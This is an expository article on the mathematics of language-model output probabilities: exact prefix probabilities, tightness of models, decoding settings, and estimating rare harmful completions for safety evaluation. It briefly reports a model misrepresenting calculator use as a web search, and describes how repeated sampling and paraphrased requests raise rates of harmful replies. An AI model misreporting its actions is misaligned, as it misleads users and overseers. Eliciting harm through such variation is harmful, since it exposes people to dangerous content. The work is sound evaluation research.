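# Exact prefix probabilities and the estimation of rare harmful completions in language models

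## Two kinds of question about what a language model will say

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT run on language models. A user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the system builds a reply by randomly drawing one small piece of text after another, using probabilities that the model recomputes at each step. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different replies, so anyone judging the system's safety has to ask how probable the bad ones are. A question about how the reply opens usually has an exact answer that takes very little computation, whereas a question about the whole reply usually has an answer that is just as definite but that nobody can compute.

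### Tokens, completions and the chain rule

The small pieces of text are called tokens. A token is typically a word or part of a word, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains. The set of all tokens is the model's vocabulary, which developers derive from a body of text before training the model and do not change afterwards. A deterministic program called the tokenizer converts text to tokens and back. A special end-of-sequence token represents no text and marks where the text ends.

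Given a prompt and the tokens generated so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Sampling means drawing one token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again, until the end-of-sequence token is drawn or the reply reaches a length limit. Everything the model generates after the prompt is the completion. A decoding rule determines how the system uses the probabilities to choose each token. Some rules don't involve chance. Greedy decoding, for example, always takes the most probable token. Together, the model, the prompt and the decoding rule determine the sampling distribution, which gives the probability of every possible completion.

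To get the probability of a sequence from the probabilities of single tokens, one multiplies. Textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) call this factorization the chain rule. For a prompt $x$ and tokens $y_1, \dots, y_k$,

$$P(y_1 \dots y_k \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

The rule involves no approximation, and it does not assume that tokens are independent of one another, because each factor already takes account of everything before it. Suppose that after some prompt the model gives the token "Sure" probability 0.001. After "Sure" it gives a comma probability 0.8, and after "Sure," it gives "here" probability 0.5. The probability that the completion begins "Sure, here" is then

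$$0.001 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.0004.$$

In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. With natural logarithms, the same calculation is −6.908 − 0.223 − 0.693 = −7.824, and $e^{-7.824}$ is again 0.0004. Programs do this because the product for a long text can be too small for the computer to store. A thousand tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.3 have a joint probability of about $10^{-523}$, which is below the smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic and would be rounded to zero. The sum of the logarithms is about −1,204, which the computer can store without difficulty.

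The 0.0004 is the probability that the completion *begins* with these three tokens. The probability that it consists of only these tokens is 0.0004 multiplied by the probability that the end-of-sequence token comes next. If the model stops after "Sure, here" with probability 0.0001, the complete text "Sure, here" has probability 0.00000004. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) include this factor in their definition in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* and remark that many authors wrongly leave it out. Omitting it would matter here because it distinguishes the probability of an opening from that of a finished text.

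### The opening and the whole

The question "Does the output begin with these tokens?" picks out the set of all completions that share a given opening. This set is called a prefix event, or a cylinder set in mathematics. It contains an enormous number of completions, but computing its probability doesn't require listing them. At every step after the opening, the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, so all the continuations together contribute a factor of 1. The probability of the event is therefore the product of the probabilities of the opening tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The formal construction also accounts for completions that never end, but the result is the same.

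"Is the whole output harmful?" picks out a set of a different sort. Harmfulness is a completion property, a yes-or-no feature that may depend on every token from first to last. Something has to decide whether a completion has it, and that something, be it a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model, is the judge. Write $h(y) = 1$ if the judge finds completion $y$ harmful and $h(y) = 0$ if not. Then

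$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, h(y),$$

where the sum runs over all completions. The chain rule supplies each term $P(y \mid x)$ exactly. The trouble is the number of terms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ sequences of 100 tokens, and the harmful ones do not in general share an opening that would let the sum collapse. Researchers therefore usually draw completions at random and count the harmful ones, which gives an estimate whose error is large, relative to the answer, when the answer is small.

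The probability of harm always depends on how replies are judged to be harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a language model to score each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. If the threshold were 0.5, the probability would be the same or higher, even though the model being tested was the same. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a simpler test for one measurement in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, checking only whether the reply contains a specific keyword. This check is fast, but it doesn't reduce the question to the probability of a single prefix. The keyword can appear at any position after any wording, so the sum still runs over a vast number of completions.

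Jones and colleagues also show how tempting it is to substitute one question for the other. They wanted to know how likely a model was to give useful instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of their experiments, they instead computed the probability of one specific output containing the instructions, or of a keyword in that output given the words before it. Either number takes less computation, since a single run of the model over the text yields it. Jones and colleagues say that the probability of a specific output may not reflect the real likelihood of useful instructions. It leaves out the probability that the model gives the same instructions in other words or after a polite preamble.

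### A toy model

A model with two possible openings shows how much the two answers can differ. Given a certain dangerous request, it opens with "Sure" with probability 0.001 and with "No" otherwise. After "Sure", the completion is harmful with probability 0.6 rather than 1, because the model sometimes agrees to help and then produces nothing useful. After "No", the completion is harmful with probability 0.0001, because the model occasionally refuses and then supplies the information anyway.

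| Opening | Probability of the opening | Probability of harm after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.0006 |
| "No" | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0000999 |
| Either | 1 | | 0.0006999 |

The probability of harm is 0.0006999. The prefix probability of "Sure" is 0.001, which overestimates it by 43 percent. The prefix probability can also be an underestimate. If harm followed "No" with probability 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the probability of harm would be 0.001599, while the prefix probability would still be 0.001. The first token's probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish them.

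About one harmful completion in seven begins with "No". If a developer prevented the model from opening with "Sure", it would always begin with "No", and the probability of harm would fall to 0.0001. A tester who looked only at the greedy reply would never see a reply that begins with "Sure", because "No" is always the more probable first token.

The toy model makes the calculation look easier than it is because its description includes the values 0.6 and 0.0001. In a real model, each of these values is a sum over all the completions that follow its opening, and it is no easier to compute than the original sum. Only the probabilities of the openings themselves take little compute.

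### Why one in a million matters

For a person who sends a handful of messages a day, a failure with probability one in a million is negligible. For the operator of a large service it is not. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with probability $10^{-6}$ of a harmful output, which makes one harmful output a day on average. If the queries are independent, the probability of at least one on a given day is

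$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63,$$

so a little more than a third of days would pass without any.

Real services are much larger than that. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At an average failure rate of one in a million, this gives 2,500 failures a day, and the probability of a day without one is practically zero. The number of messages has probably grown since. OpenAI reported then that more than half a billion people used its tools, while Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports 1.2 billion active users.

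Testing before release cannot measure such low rates simply by drawing more samples. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior at that limit would occur 12,500 times daily. OpenAI adds that a million samples are unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 10 percent.

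### Random outputs and random prompts

A rate such as "one in a million messages" combines two sources of chance. The model samples its output, so the same prompt may or may not lead to a harmful completion. Users' prompts also vary, and most offer little opportunity for harm. Angell and colleagues treat these as separate axes of safety evaluation. They use "query-risk" for the probability of a harmful output given one fixed prompt, which is 0.0006999 in the toy model. Jones and colleagues use "elicitation probability" for the same quantity, but apply it to any behavior, not just harm.

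OpenAI's replay method measures an average over both prompts and replies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues draw user messages uniformly from past traffic, generate a reply to each and have a language model grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. One of these is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. In real use of GPT-5.4 it occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 turns. That rate would be the same if every prompt had a 0.000352 probability of triggering the behavior or if only one prompt in about 2,800 triggered it, but did so every time. As long as each new prompt is drawn independently from the same traffic and receives a single reply, the two situations produce the same number of failures on average. They differ when someone repeats a prompt.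 Ten more attempts would produce the behavior with a probability of about 0.35 percent in the first situation, while in the second a user who has found a triggering prompt would get it on every attempt.

With the per-prompt probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ in hand, one can work out the risk for a whole set of prompts. Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk, the probability that one reply to each of $n$ prompts includes at least one instance of the behavior, as

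$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) \cdots (1 - p_n).$$

If a thousand prompts each have the toy model's probability of 0.0006999, their aggregate risk is about 50 percent. The per-prompt probabilities cannot be recovered from the aggregate, because many different sets of them produce the same number.

Most safety tests vary the prompt and look at one or a few replies to each. Angell and colleagues instead kept the prompts fixed and varied the output. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests in plain wording, without any tricks to get around safety training, and drew 10,000 replies to each request. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. These figures depend heavily on how accurately the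 judge identifies harmful replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would produce an apparent hit for about 63 percent of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs much less often than this, at least on Olmo's replies, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Holding the prompt fixed means holding its exact wording fixed. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully with probability $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to the original wording and 0.19 to the worst paraphrase, about 200,000 times as high.

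## Why the probability of a fixed prefix is exact

Let $\pi(y)$ be the product that the chain rule gives for a token sequence $y = y_1 \dots y_k$, with the prompt fixed and omitted from the notation. This product is the probability of a prefix event only if the total probability of all continuations, given $y$, is 1. The total is 1 for continuations of a fixed length, but completions vary in length, and some could go on forever unless the system imposes a limit. The total must include all of them.

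In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) treat the case where output length has no limit. From the next-token probabilities alone, they construct a single distribution over all finite and infinite outputs that agrees with the chain rule on every prefix. They use measure theory, the branch of mathematics that assigns sizes, including probabilities, to sets.

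### Tossing a coin forever

The probability of a set of infinite sequences is not always the sum of the probabilities of its members. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. This corresponds to a language model with two tokens, heads and tails, that gives each a probability of 1/2 at every step and never stops. Any one infinite sequence of tosses has a probability smaller than $1/2^n$ for every $n$, so its probability is 0. These probabilities sum to 0, but the set of all sequences has probability 1 because the coin is certain to produce one of them.

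The axioms of probability avoid this contradiction because they require probabilities to add up only over countable collections, whose members can be arranged in a list. The finite texts over a fixed vocabulary are countable because one can list the empty text, then all texts of one token, then all texts of two tokens, and so on. Infinite sequences of tosses are uncountable, since any list of them omits a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first toss, from the second entry in its second toss, and so on.

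Another difficulty is that no distribution can assign a probability to every set of infinite toss sequences while giving each single sequence probability 0, at least if one accepts two assumptions about infinite sets, the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. Du and colleagues derive this from a theorem that Stanisław Ulam published in 1930. The construction therefore begins with simple sets whose probabilities are obvious, and extends the probabilities only to sets that can be built from these by taking complements and countable unions.

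### From prefixes to a distribution over outputs

The outcomes in the construction are all the infinite sequences of tokens. The end-of-sequence token counts as an ordinary token, so it can appear anywhere and more than once. A real system stops at the first one, but here every sequence continues forever so that all outcomes have the same length. A later step removes any tokens after the first end-of-sequence token.

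A cylinder set $C(H)$ is defined by a length $k$ and a set $H$ of sequences of $k$ tokens. It contains every infinite sequence whose first $k$ tokens form a member of $H$. If $H$ has only one member, $C(H)$ is a prefix event. The cylinder sets form an algebra, meaning that the whole space is a cylinder set, and so are the complement of any cylinder set and the union of any two. For instance, the complement of "begins with 'Sure'" is "begins with any other token". We can combine a condition on the first token with a condition on the first three by rewriting the shorter condition as a list of three-token openings.

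The chain rule then supplies a probability for each cylinder set:

$$P_0(C(H)) = \sum_{y \in H} \pi(y).$$

The same set can have several descriptions, and the formula has to give the same probability for all of them. In the coin example, "begins with heads" is the same set as "begins with heads-heads or heads-tails", and 1/2 = 1/4 + 1/4. In general, the probabilities match because the next-token probabilities always sum to 1.

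The probability of a fixed prefix is a product of $k$ numbers that the model computes, and no later step of the construction changes it. The remaining steps are for events that can't always be determined from a fixed number of tokens, such as "the output ends eventually" or "this word appears somewhere in the output".

Such events are unions of infinitely many cylinder sets, so the probabilities must also be consistent over infinite unions. If a cylinder set is the union of infinitely many non-overlapping cylinder sets, its probability must equal the sum of theirs. This property is called countable additivity, and it makes $P_0$ a pre-measure. Du and colleagues reduce countable additivity to showing that if $C_1 \supset C_2 \supset \dots$ are cylinder sets and no sequence belongs to all of them, their probabilities tend to 0.

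One of the sets must be empty. Suppose none is, and pick a sequence from each. The vocabulary is finite, so infinitely many of the picked sequences have the same first token. Infinitely many of those have the same second token, and so on. These shared tokens form an infinite sequence that belongs to every $C_n$, because membership in $C_n$ depends on finitely many tokens and some picked sequence in $C_n$ has those same tokens. This contradicts the assumption that the sets have no sequence in common. Du and colleagues present the idea using compactness, a property that makes infinite spaces behave in some ways like finite ones. A finite vocabulary is compact, so by Tychonoff's theorem the space of infinite sequences over it is compact too. Cantor's intersection theorem then guarantees that shrinking, nonempty compact sets have a point in common.

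Carathéodory's extension theorem completes the distribution over infinite sequences. The probabilities that a pre-measure assigns to the sets in an algebra extend in exactly one way to the smallest family of sets that contains the algebra and is closed under complements and countable unions. The sets in this family are the measurable events. Two models with the same next-token probabilities therefore assign the same probability to every measurable event. Most sets of infinite sequences lie outside this family, although mathematicians have rarely constructed an explicit example.

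The last step maps each infinite sequence to an output $Y$. If the sequence contains an end-of-sequence token, the map keeps only what comes before the first one. Otherwise it leaves the sequence unchanged. The probability that $Y$ belongs to a given set of outputs is the probability of the set of all infinite sequences that the map sends there.

Each finite text is a measurable event under this construction. There are only countably many finite texts, so every set of them is also measurable. The finite completions that a judge labels harmful therefore have a definite total probability, whatever rule the judge applies.

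### Beginning with a text and being that text

The construction also yields the distinction between an opening and a finished text. The infinite sequences behind the event that $Y$ begins with $y$ are all those that open with $y$, so its probability is $\pi(y)$. For $Y$ to be exactly $y$, the end-of-sequence token, written EOS, must come next:

$$P(Y = y) = \pi(y)\; p(\text{EOS} \mid y).$$

Rearranging gives

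$$p(\text{EOS} \mid y) = \frac{P(Y = y)}{P(Y \text{ begins with } y)}.$$

The end-of-sequence probability is thus the conditional probability that the output is exactly $y$, given that it begins with $y$.

One can also start with a distribution over finite texts and derive the next-token probabilities from it, as Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) do in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. They define the prefix probability of $y$ as the total probability of all finite texts that begin with $y$, and the end-of-sequence probability as the ratio above. Where the prefix probability is 0, the ratio is undefined, and they set the end-of-sequence probability to 1. Every distribution over finite texts yields next-token probabilities in this way, but next-token probabilities can sum to 1 at every step without coming from any such distribution.

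### Models that may never stop

Du and colleagues demonstrate this with a bigram model, in which the next token depends only on the current one. Besides the end-of-sequence token, the vocabulary consists of *a* and *b*, and the output always starts with *a*. After an *a*, the model generates another *a* with probability 0.7, generates *b* with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After a *b*, it can only generate another *b*. Every finite output is therefore a string of *a*'s, and the total probability of all finite outputs is

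$$0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.7^2 \times 0.1 + \cdots = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.7} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The other 2/3 is the probability of outputs that reach *b* and never end. In such a model, the two definitions of prefix probability give different values. The chain rule gives the prefix *ab* a probability of 0.2, and the output does begin with *ab* a fifth of the time. But no finite output begins with *ab*, so a sum over finite texts gives 0.

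A model is tight if it produces an infinite output with probability 0 or, equivalently, if the probabilities of all finite outputs add up to 1. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) states this condition in terms of a stopping time, the step at which the end-of-sequence token first appears. The model is tight if this time is finite with probability 1.

For tight models, the two definitions of prefix probability agree. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on a program for verifying properties of language models, gives a short proof without measure theory. At any length $n$, the prefix probability is the probability of completions that have ended by then plus the probability of those still running. The second term is at most the probability that the model generates $n$ tokens without stopping. In a tight model this tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so the probabilities of the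 completions that end sum to the prefix probability.

Whether a model is tight depends on how fast its chance of stopping shrinks. Let $q_t$ be the probability that it stops at step $t$, given that it has not stopped before. This is an average of the end-of-sequence probabilities after all prefixes of $t-1$ tokens, weighted by the probabilities of those prefixes. The model is still running after $T$ steps with probability

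$$(1 - q_1)(1 - q_2) \cdots (1 - q_T).$$

A model is tight if and only if $q_t = 1$ at some step or the sum $q_1 + q_2 + \cdots$ is infinite. Du and colleagues credit this divergence criterion to earlier work by Meister and colleagues. If the sum is infinite, the model is tight because $1 - q \le e^{-q}$, so the product above is at most $e^{-(q_1 + \cdots + q_T)}$, which tends to 0 as $T$ grows. Now suppose that the sum is finite and no $q_t$ equals 1. The terms from some step onward then add up to less than 1/2. The model reaches that step with positive probability, and its chance of ever stopping after that is less than 1/2, so infinite outputs have positive probability.

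A language model may never stop generating, even if the end-of-sequence probability is positive at every step. Du and colleagues show this with a recurrent neural network, an older type of model that updates an internal state after each token. Their network has one ordinary token, and its state is a number that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step. The state is the ordinary token's score, while the end-of-sequence token always has score 0. The softmax function, which converts scores to positive probabilities that sum to 1, gives a stopping probability of $1/(e^t + 1)$ when the state is $t$. These probabilities shrink so fast that about 30 percent of outputs never end. Once the network has generated ten tokens, the probability that it will ever stop is about 0.00007.

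A different update rule makes the state grow like the logarithm of $t$. The stopping probability at step $t$ is then $1/(t+1)$, which also tends to 0, but slowly enough that the sum over all steps is infinite.

| Model | Probability of stopping at successive steps | Sum of these | Total for finite outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram, *b* repeats forever | 0, 0.1, 0.078, 0.059, … | about 0.39 | 1/3 |
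| Same bigram, but *b* leads to a stop with probability 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, … | infinite | 1 |
| Recurrent network, state grows like $t$ | 0.5, 0.269, 0.119, 0.047, … | about 0.96 | about 0.702 |
| Recurrent network, state grows like $\log t$ | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, … | infinite | 1 |

A model can be tight even if its end-of-sequence probability is zero at some steps. For example, a model that stops with probability 0.1 at each even step and never at odd steps is tight.

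Nor does tightness mean that outputs are short. With stopping probability $1/(t+1)$, the model is still running after $T$ steps with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \cdots \times \frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

So about one output in a thousand has at least a thousand tokens, and about one in a million has at least a million. An output ends with probability 1, but the average length is infinite.

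The exact $q_t$ can be hard to calculate because it averages over all prefixes of a given length, so Du and colleagues mostly use a simpler test. If the end-of-sequence probability at step $t$ is at least $f(t)$ after every possible prefix, and the sum of the $f(t)$ is infinite, the model is tight.

### Why fixed-depth transformers are tight

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feedforward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Du and colleagues prove that every such model is tight by showing that its end-of-sequence probability is at least some positive constant $\varepsilon$, however long the text is.

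The vectors that enter the first layer are bounded, because each is the sum of one of finitely many token vectors and a position vector whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The attention block replaces each vector with a weighted average whose weights are positive and sum to 1. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, however many vectors it includes, so the bound doesn't depend on the text's length. The remaining operations are continuous functions that act on each position separately. A continuous function maps a compact (closed and bounded) set to another compact set. Repeating the argument for each of the finitely many blocks gives one compact set that contains all possible final vectors for texts of all lengths.

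The end-of-sequence probability is a continuous function of the final vector, and softmax never outputs exactly 0. A positive continuous function on a compact set has a positive minimum, here $\varepsilon$. The infinite sum $\varepsilon + \varepsilon + \cdots$ diverges, so the model is tight. The probability that it is still generating after $t$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so its average output length is finite, whereas the logarithmic recurrent network's is not.

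The argument does not hold for every recurrent network because these networks apply their update once per token, so the number of operations grows with the text and the state can grow with it. If the update keeps the state within fixed limits, as with the common functions tanh and sigmoid, the network is tight too.

The theorem leaves open how small $\varepsilon$ is. In their analysis of recurrent networks, Du and colleagues derive a bound that depends only on the softmax output and so applies to transformers as well:

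$$p(\text{EOS} \mid y) \ge \frac{1}{1 + |V|\, e^{kr}}.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of ordinary tokens, $r$ is the greatest possible length of the final vector, and $k$ is the greatest distance between the end-of-sequence token's output vector and any other token's. For illustration, with 100,000 tokens and $kr = 30$, the bound is about $10^{-18}$. Real end-of-sequence probabilities can be much higher, but a bound this small still allows outputs too long for anyone to wait for.

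The proof also assumes a fixed depth, a finite vocabulary, bounded position vectors, continuous activation functions, and softmax in both the attention blocks and the output. Du and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover output functions that can assign probability 0 to some tokens. Decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens raise the same problem. Greedy decoding can prevent even a tight model from stopping. In the tight bigram model, the most probable token after *a* is another *a*, so greedy decoding generates *a* forever.

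Later accounts have mostly adopted the theorem unchanged. Cotterell and colleagues base their treatment of tightness on it, and in September 2026 Aboulalaâ still cited it as proof that "the usual model families are tight". That wording is a little too broad, since the recurrent network whose state grows linearly is a counterexample.

Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) impose a stronger condition in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, which studies transformers with hard attention, where each position takes information from a single position instead of averaging over many. Their definition requires the finite continuations of every prefix to have total probability 1, which rules out dead ends and endless loops. Tightness already implies this for every prefix that the model can generate, so the conditions differ only for prefixes with probability 0. For example,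 a tight bigram model might never generate *b* itself, but repeat *b* forever if a user supplied it as the start of the reply. With a softmax output, no prefix has probability 0, so the two conditions are the same.

### A definite number without a method for finding it

Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that every measurable event has exactly one probability, but it gives no procedure for calculating it. The usual proof takes every covering of the event by countably many cylinder sets, adds up the probabilities in each covering, and defines the event's probability as the greatest lower bound of these totals. There are infinitely many coverings, so this definition is not a practical way to compute the probability. Du and colleagues leave questions of computability to future work.

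The total probability of finite outputs illustrates the gap. For models with finitely many states, such as the bigram models, Du and colleagues give a formula that requires inverting a matrix. In the leaking bigram model, the matrix is the single number 1 − 0.7, and the formula gives 0.1/0.3. For recurrent networks the total is also well defined, but *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether it equals 1.

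The proof uses a network that carries out a computation while it generates text. If two particular neurons always have equal values, the stopping probability shrinks so rapidly that finite outputs receive less than 15 percent of the probability. If the neurons ever differ, the stopping probability eventually rises and the network is tight, meaning that finite outputs receive all of the probability. An algorithm that could decide whether a network is tight could therefore also decide whether the neurons ever differ, which no algorithm can do for every network.

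Such results concern idealized networks. In *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2023) show that recurrent language models with rational weights and unbounded computation time can simulate a broad class of probabilistic Turing machines, which are abstract computers that make random choices. They treat this as an upper bound on what recurrent models can do, because practical ones process a token at every step, with no extra computation time between tokens. The undecidability result also doesn't apply to the transformers covered by Du and colleagues' theorem, because those transformers are already known to be tight.

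If a model is tight, its next-token probabilities are computable and the judge always reaches a verdict, one can in principle approximate the total probability of harmful texts as closely as needed. One goes through all texts in order of length, adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones and stops when the unfinished prefixes have a negligible total probability. Tightness ensures that this total eventually becomes negligible. In the leaking bigram model it never does, because at least 2/3 of the probability remains unfinished at every length. For a real model, there are too many texts for this method to be practical.

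If the system cuts off every output after $L$ tokens, there are finitely many possible outputs. Every set of outputs is then an event whose probability is a finite sum, so the extension theorem is unnecessary. The probability of a prefix within the limit is still the same product. The probability that a whole completion has a given property is a sum that usually still has far too many terms to compute.

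## How decoding settings, length limits and hardware change the distribution

So far the product formula has used the model's own next-token probabilities, but deployed systems often change them before sampling. An operator may sharpen the probabilities, discard unlikely tokens, cut replies off at a maximum length or pick the best of several drafts, and each choice changes the distribution of replies. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, use one symbol for the model's distribution and another for the distribution that a decoding rule induces. Much confusion about prefix probabilities comes from mixing up these two distributions.

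### Rules that depend only on the prefix

The commonest setting is temperature. A temperature $T$ raises every next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$q(v \mid y) = \frac{p(v \mid y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{w} p(w \mid y)^{1/T}}.$$

Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the more probable tokens, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Programs treat temperature 0 as greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

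All these rules compute new next-token probabilities $q$ from the model's probabilities $p$ and the text so far. These also sum to 1 at every step, so the argument for prefix events still holds with $q$ in place of $p$. The probability that the output begins with $y_1 \dots y_k$ is exactly $q(y_1)\,q(y_2 \mid y_1) \cdots q(y_k \mid y_1 \dots y_{k-1})$.

The difference between $p$ and $q$ can be enormous for rare tokens. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some step, with probabilities 0.997 and 0.003. At temperature 0.5 the rarer one has probability

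$$\frac{0.003^2}{0.997^2 + 0.003^2} \approx 9.1 \times 10^{-6}.$$

| Decoding rule | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.999991 | 0.0000091 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.948 | 0.052 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, then top-p at 0.95 | 0.948 | 0.052 |
| Top-p at 0.95, then temperature 2 | 1 | 0 |

Top-p at 0.95 removes the rare token because the common token's probability alone exceeds the threshold. The last two rows apply the same settings in different orders. If temperature 2 is applied first, the common token's probability falls just below 0.95, so top-p keeps both tokens. The distribution therefore depends on the order in which the program applies the settings as well as on their values.

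In the toy model of the first section, top-p at 0.95 would block the opening "Sure" in the same way. A harmful reply that begins with "No" could still be generated if top-p kept each of its tokens. Its probability could even rise, because rescaling increases the probabilities of the tokens that top-p keeps. At a threshold of 0.95, each token's probability can rise by a factor of at most 1/0.95, so the probability of a 100-token reply could rise by a factor of up to about 169.

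### Which log-probabilities an evaluator can get

Anyone who computes a prefix probability from an interface's log-probabilities needs to know whether they describe $p$ or $q$. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, they are the model's raw values, according to answers in two threads on its user forum. *How to get probs directly* says that the program computes them before it applies temperature, top-k or top-p. *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text* adds that adjusted values were planned but not yet available. A code change proposed for vLLM introduces a mode called "processed_logprobs", which returns the final values after temperature and truncation. The developer said that some training methods need them.

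In the two-token example at temperature 0.5, the rare token's raw log-probability is −5.81, but the system samples it with log-probability −11.61. The raw figure therefore overstates the token's probability by a factor of about 331. For a prefix with three such tokens, the factor is about 36 million. Under top-p sampling, the raw figure would give a positive probability to a prefix that the system can never produce. Converting raw values exactly to another temperature requires values for the whole vocabulary, not just the few most probable tokens, because the denominator sums over every token.

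Commercial interfaces may not provide log-probabilities or let users change decoding settings. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models in the GPT-5 series, but did get some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. Microsoft's documentation for reasoning models listed log-probabilities, temperature and top-p as unsupported. When log-probabilities are unavailable, the prefix probability is still an exact product inside the provider's system, but an outsider has to estimate it by sampling.

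### Truncation can remove the end of the text

Top-k and top-p can discard the end-of-sequence token like any other. For example, the tight bigram model from the previous section stops with probability 0.1 after either *a* or *b*. Top-p at 0.85 removes the end-of-sequence token in both cases because the other tokens already have a total probability of 0.9, so the total probability of finite outputs falls from 1 to 0. Top-k with $k = 2$ leaves that total at 1. It prevents the model from stopping directly after *a*, where both other tokens are more probable, but the model eventually reaches *b*, after which it can only produce another *b* or stop.

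Welleck and colleagues proved in 2020 that any decoding rule that always discards at least the least probable token can make a tight model generate forever. They constructed a recurrent network whose internal state stays within fixed limits, which makes the network tight. Its ordinary tokens always have positive scores and its end-of-sequence token always has a negative one. The end-of-sequence token therefore ranks last at every step, so any such rule always discards it and generation never ends. The tightness theorem for fixed-depth transformers does not guarantee that generation ends under such rules.

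The remedy is to keep the end-of-sequence token in the truncated set whatever its rank. Rescaling can then only increase the token's probability, so any lower bound on that probability in the original model still holds after truncation. Welleck and colleagues also built self-terminating models, in which the end-of-sequence probability rises at every step until even greedy decoding must select it.

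Their experiments show that the problem also arises outside specially constructed examples. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, on Wikipedia text, gave it the first ten tokens of passages and decoded greedily. After 500 tokens, 37.91 percent of the continuations had not ended. All continuations from the self-terminating version ended within that limit, but it predicted text less well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 27.25 instead of 20.92. For recurrent networks with a limit of 1,500 tokens, greedy decoding left about 12 percent of continuations unfinished for one type of network and 1.5 percent for another. Top-p sampling at 0.2, an unusually restrictive setting, left 0.06 and 0.13 percent unfinished, and sampling from the unmodified probabilities left none.

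However, a long sample would not necessarily have continued forever. With the remedy in place, 0.04 percent of one network's top-p samples still reached 1,500 tokens, even though the theorem guarantees that they would have stopped eventually. The rates also come from models far weaker than current chat systems.

### What a length limit does

Real systems avoid endless output by stopping after some maximum number of tokens, $L$. Prefixes within the limit keep their probabilities, but the distribution of finished texts changes. Let $\pi_q(y)$ be the product of the decoding rule's next-token probabilities for $y$. The probability that the output is exactly $y$ is then

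$$P_L(Y = y) = \begin{cases} \pi_q(y)\, q(\text{EOS} \mid y) & \text{if } y \text{ has fewer than } L \text{ tokens,} \\ \pi_q(y) & \text{if } y \text{ has exactly } L \text{ tokens.} \end{cases}$$

The probability of a text that reaches the limit of $L$ tokens has no factor for stopping, because the system stops there regardless of what the model would have generated next. All completions that share those $L$ tokens become the same cut-off text.

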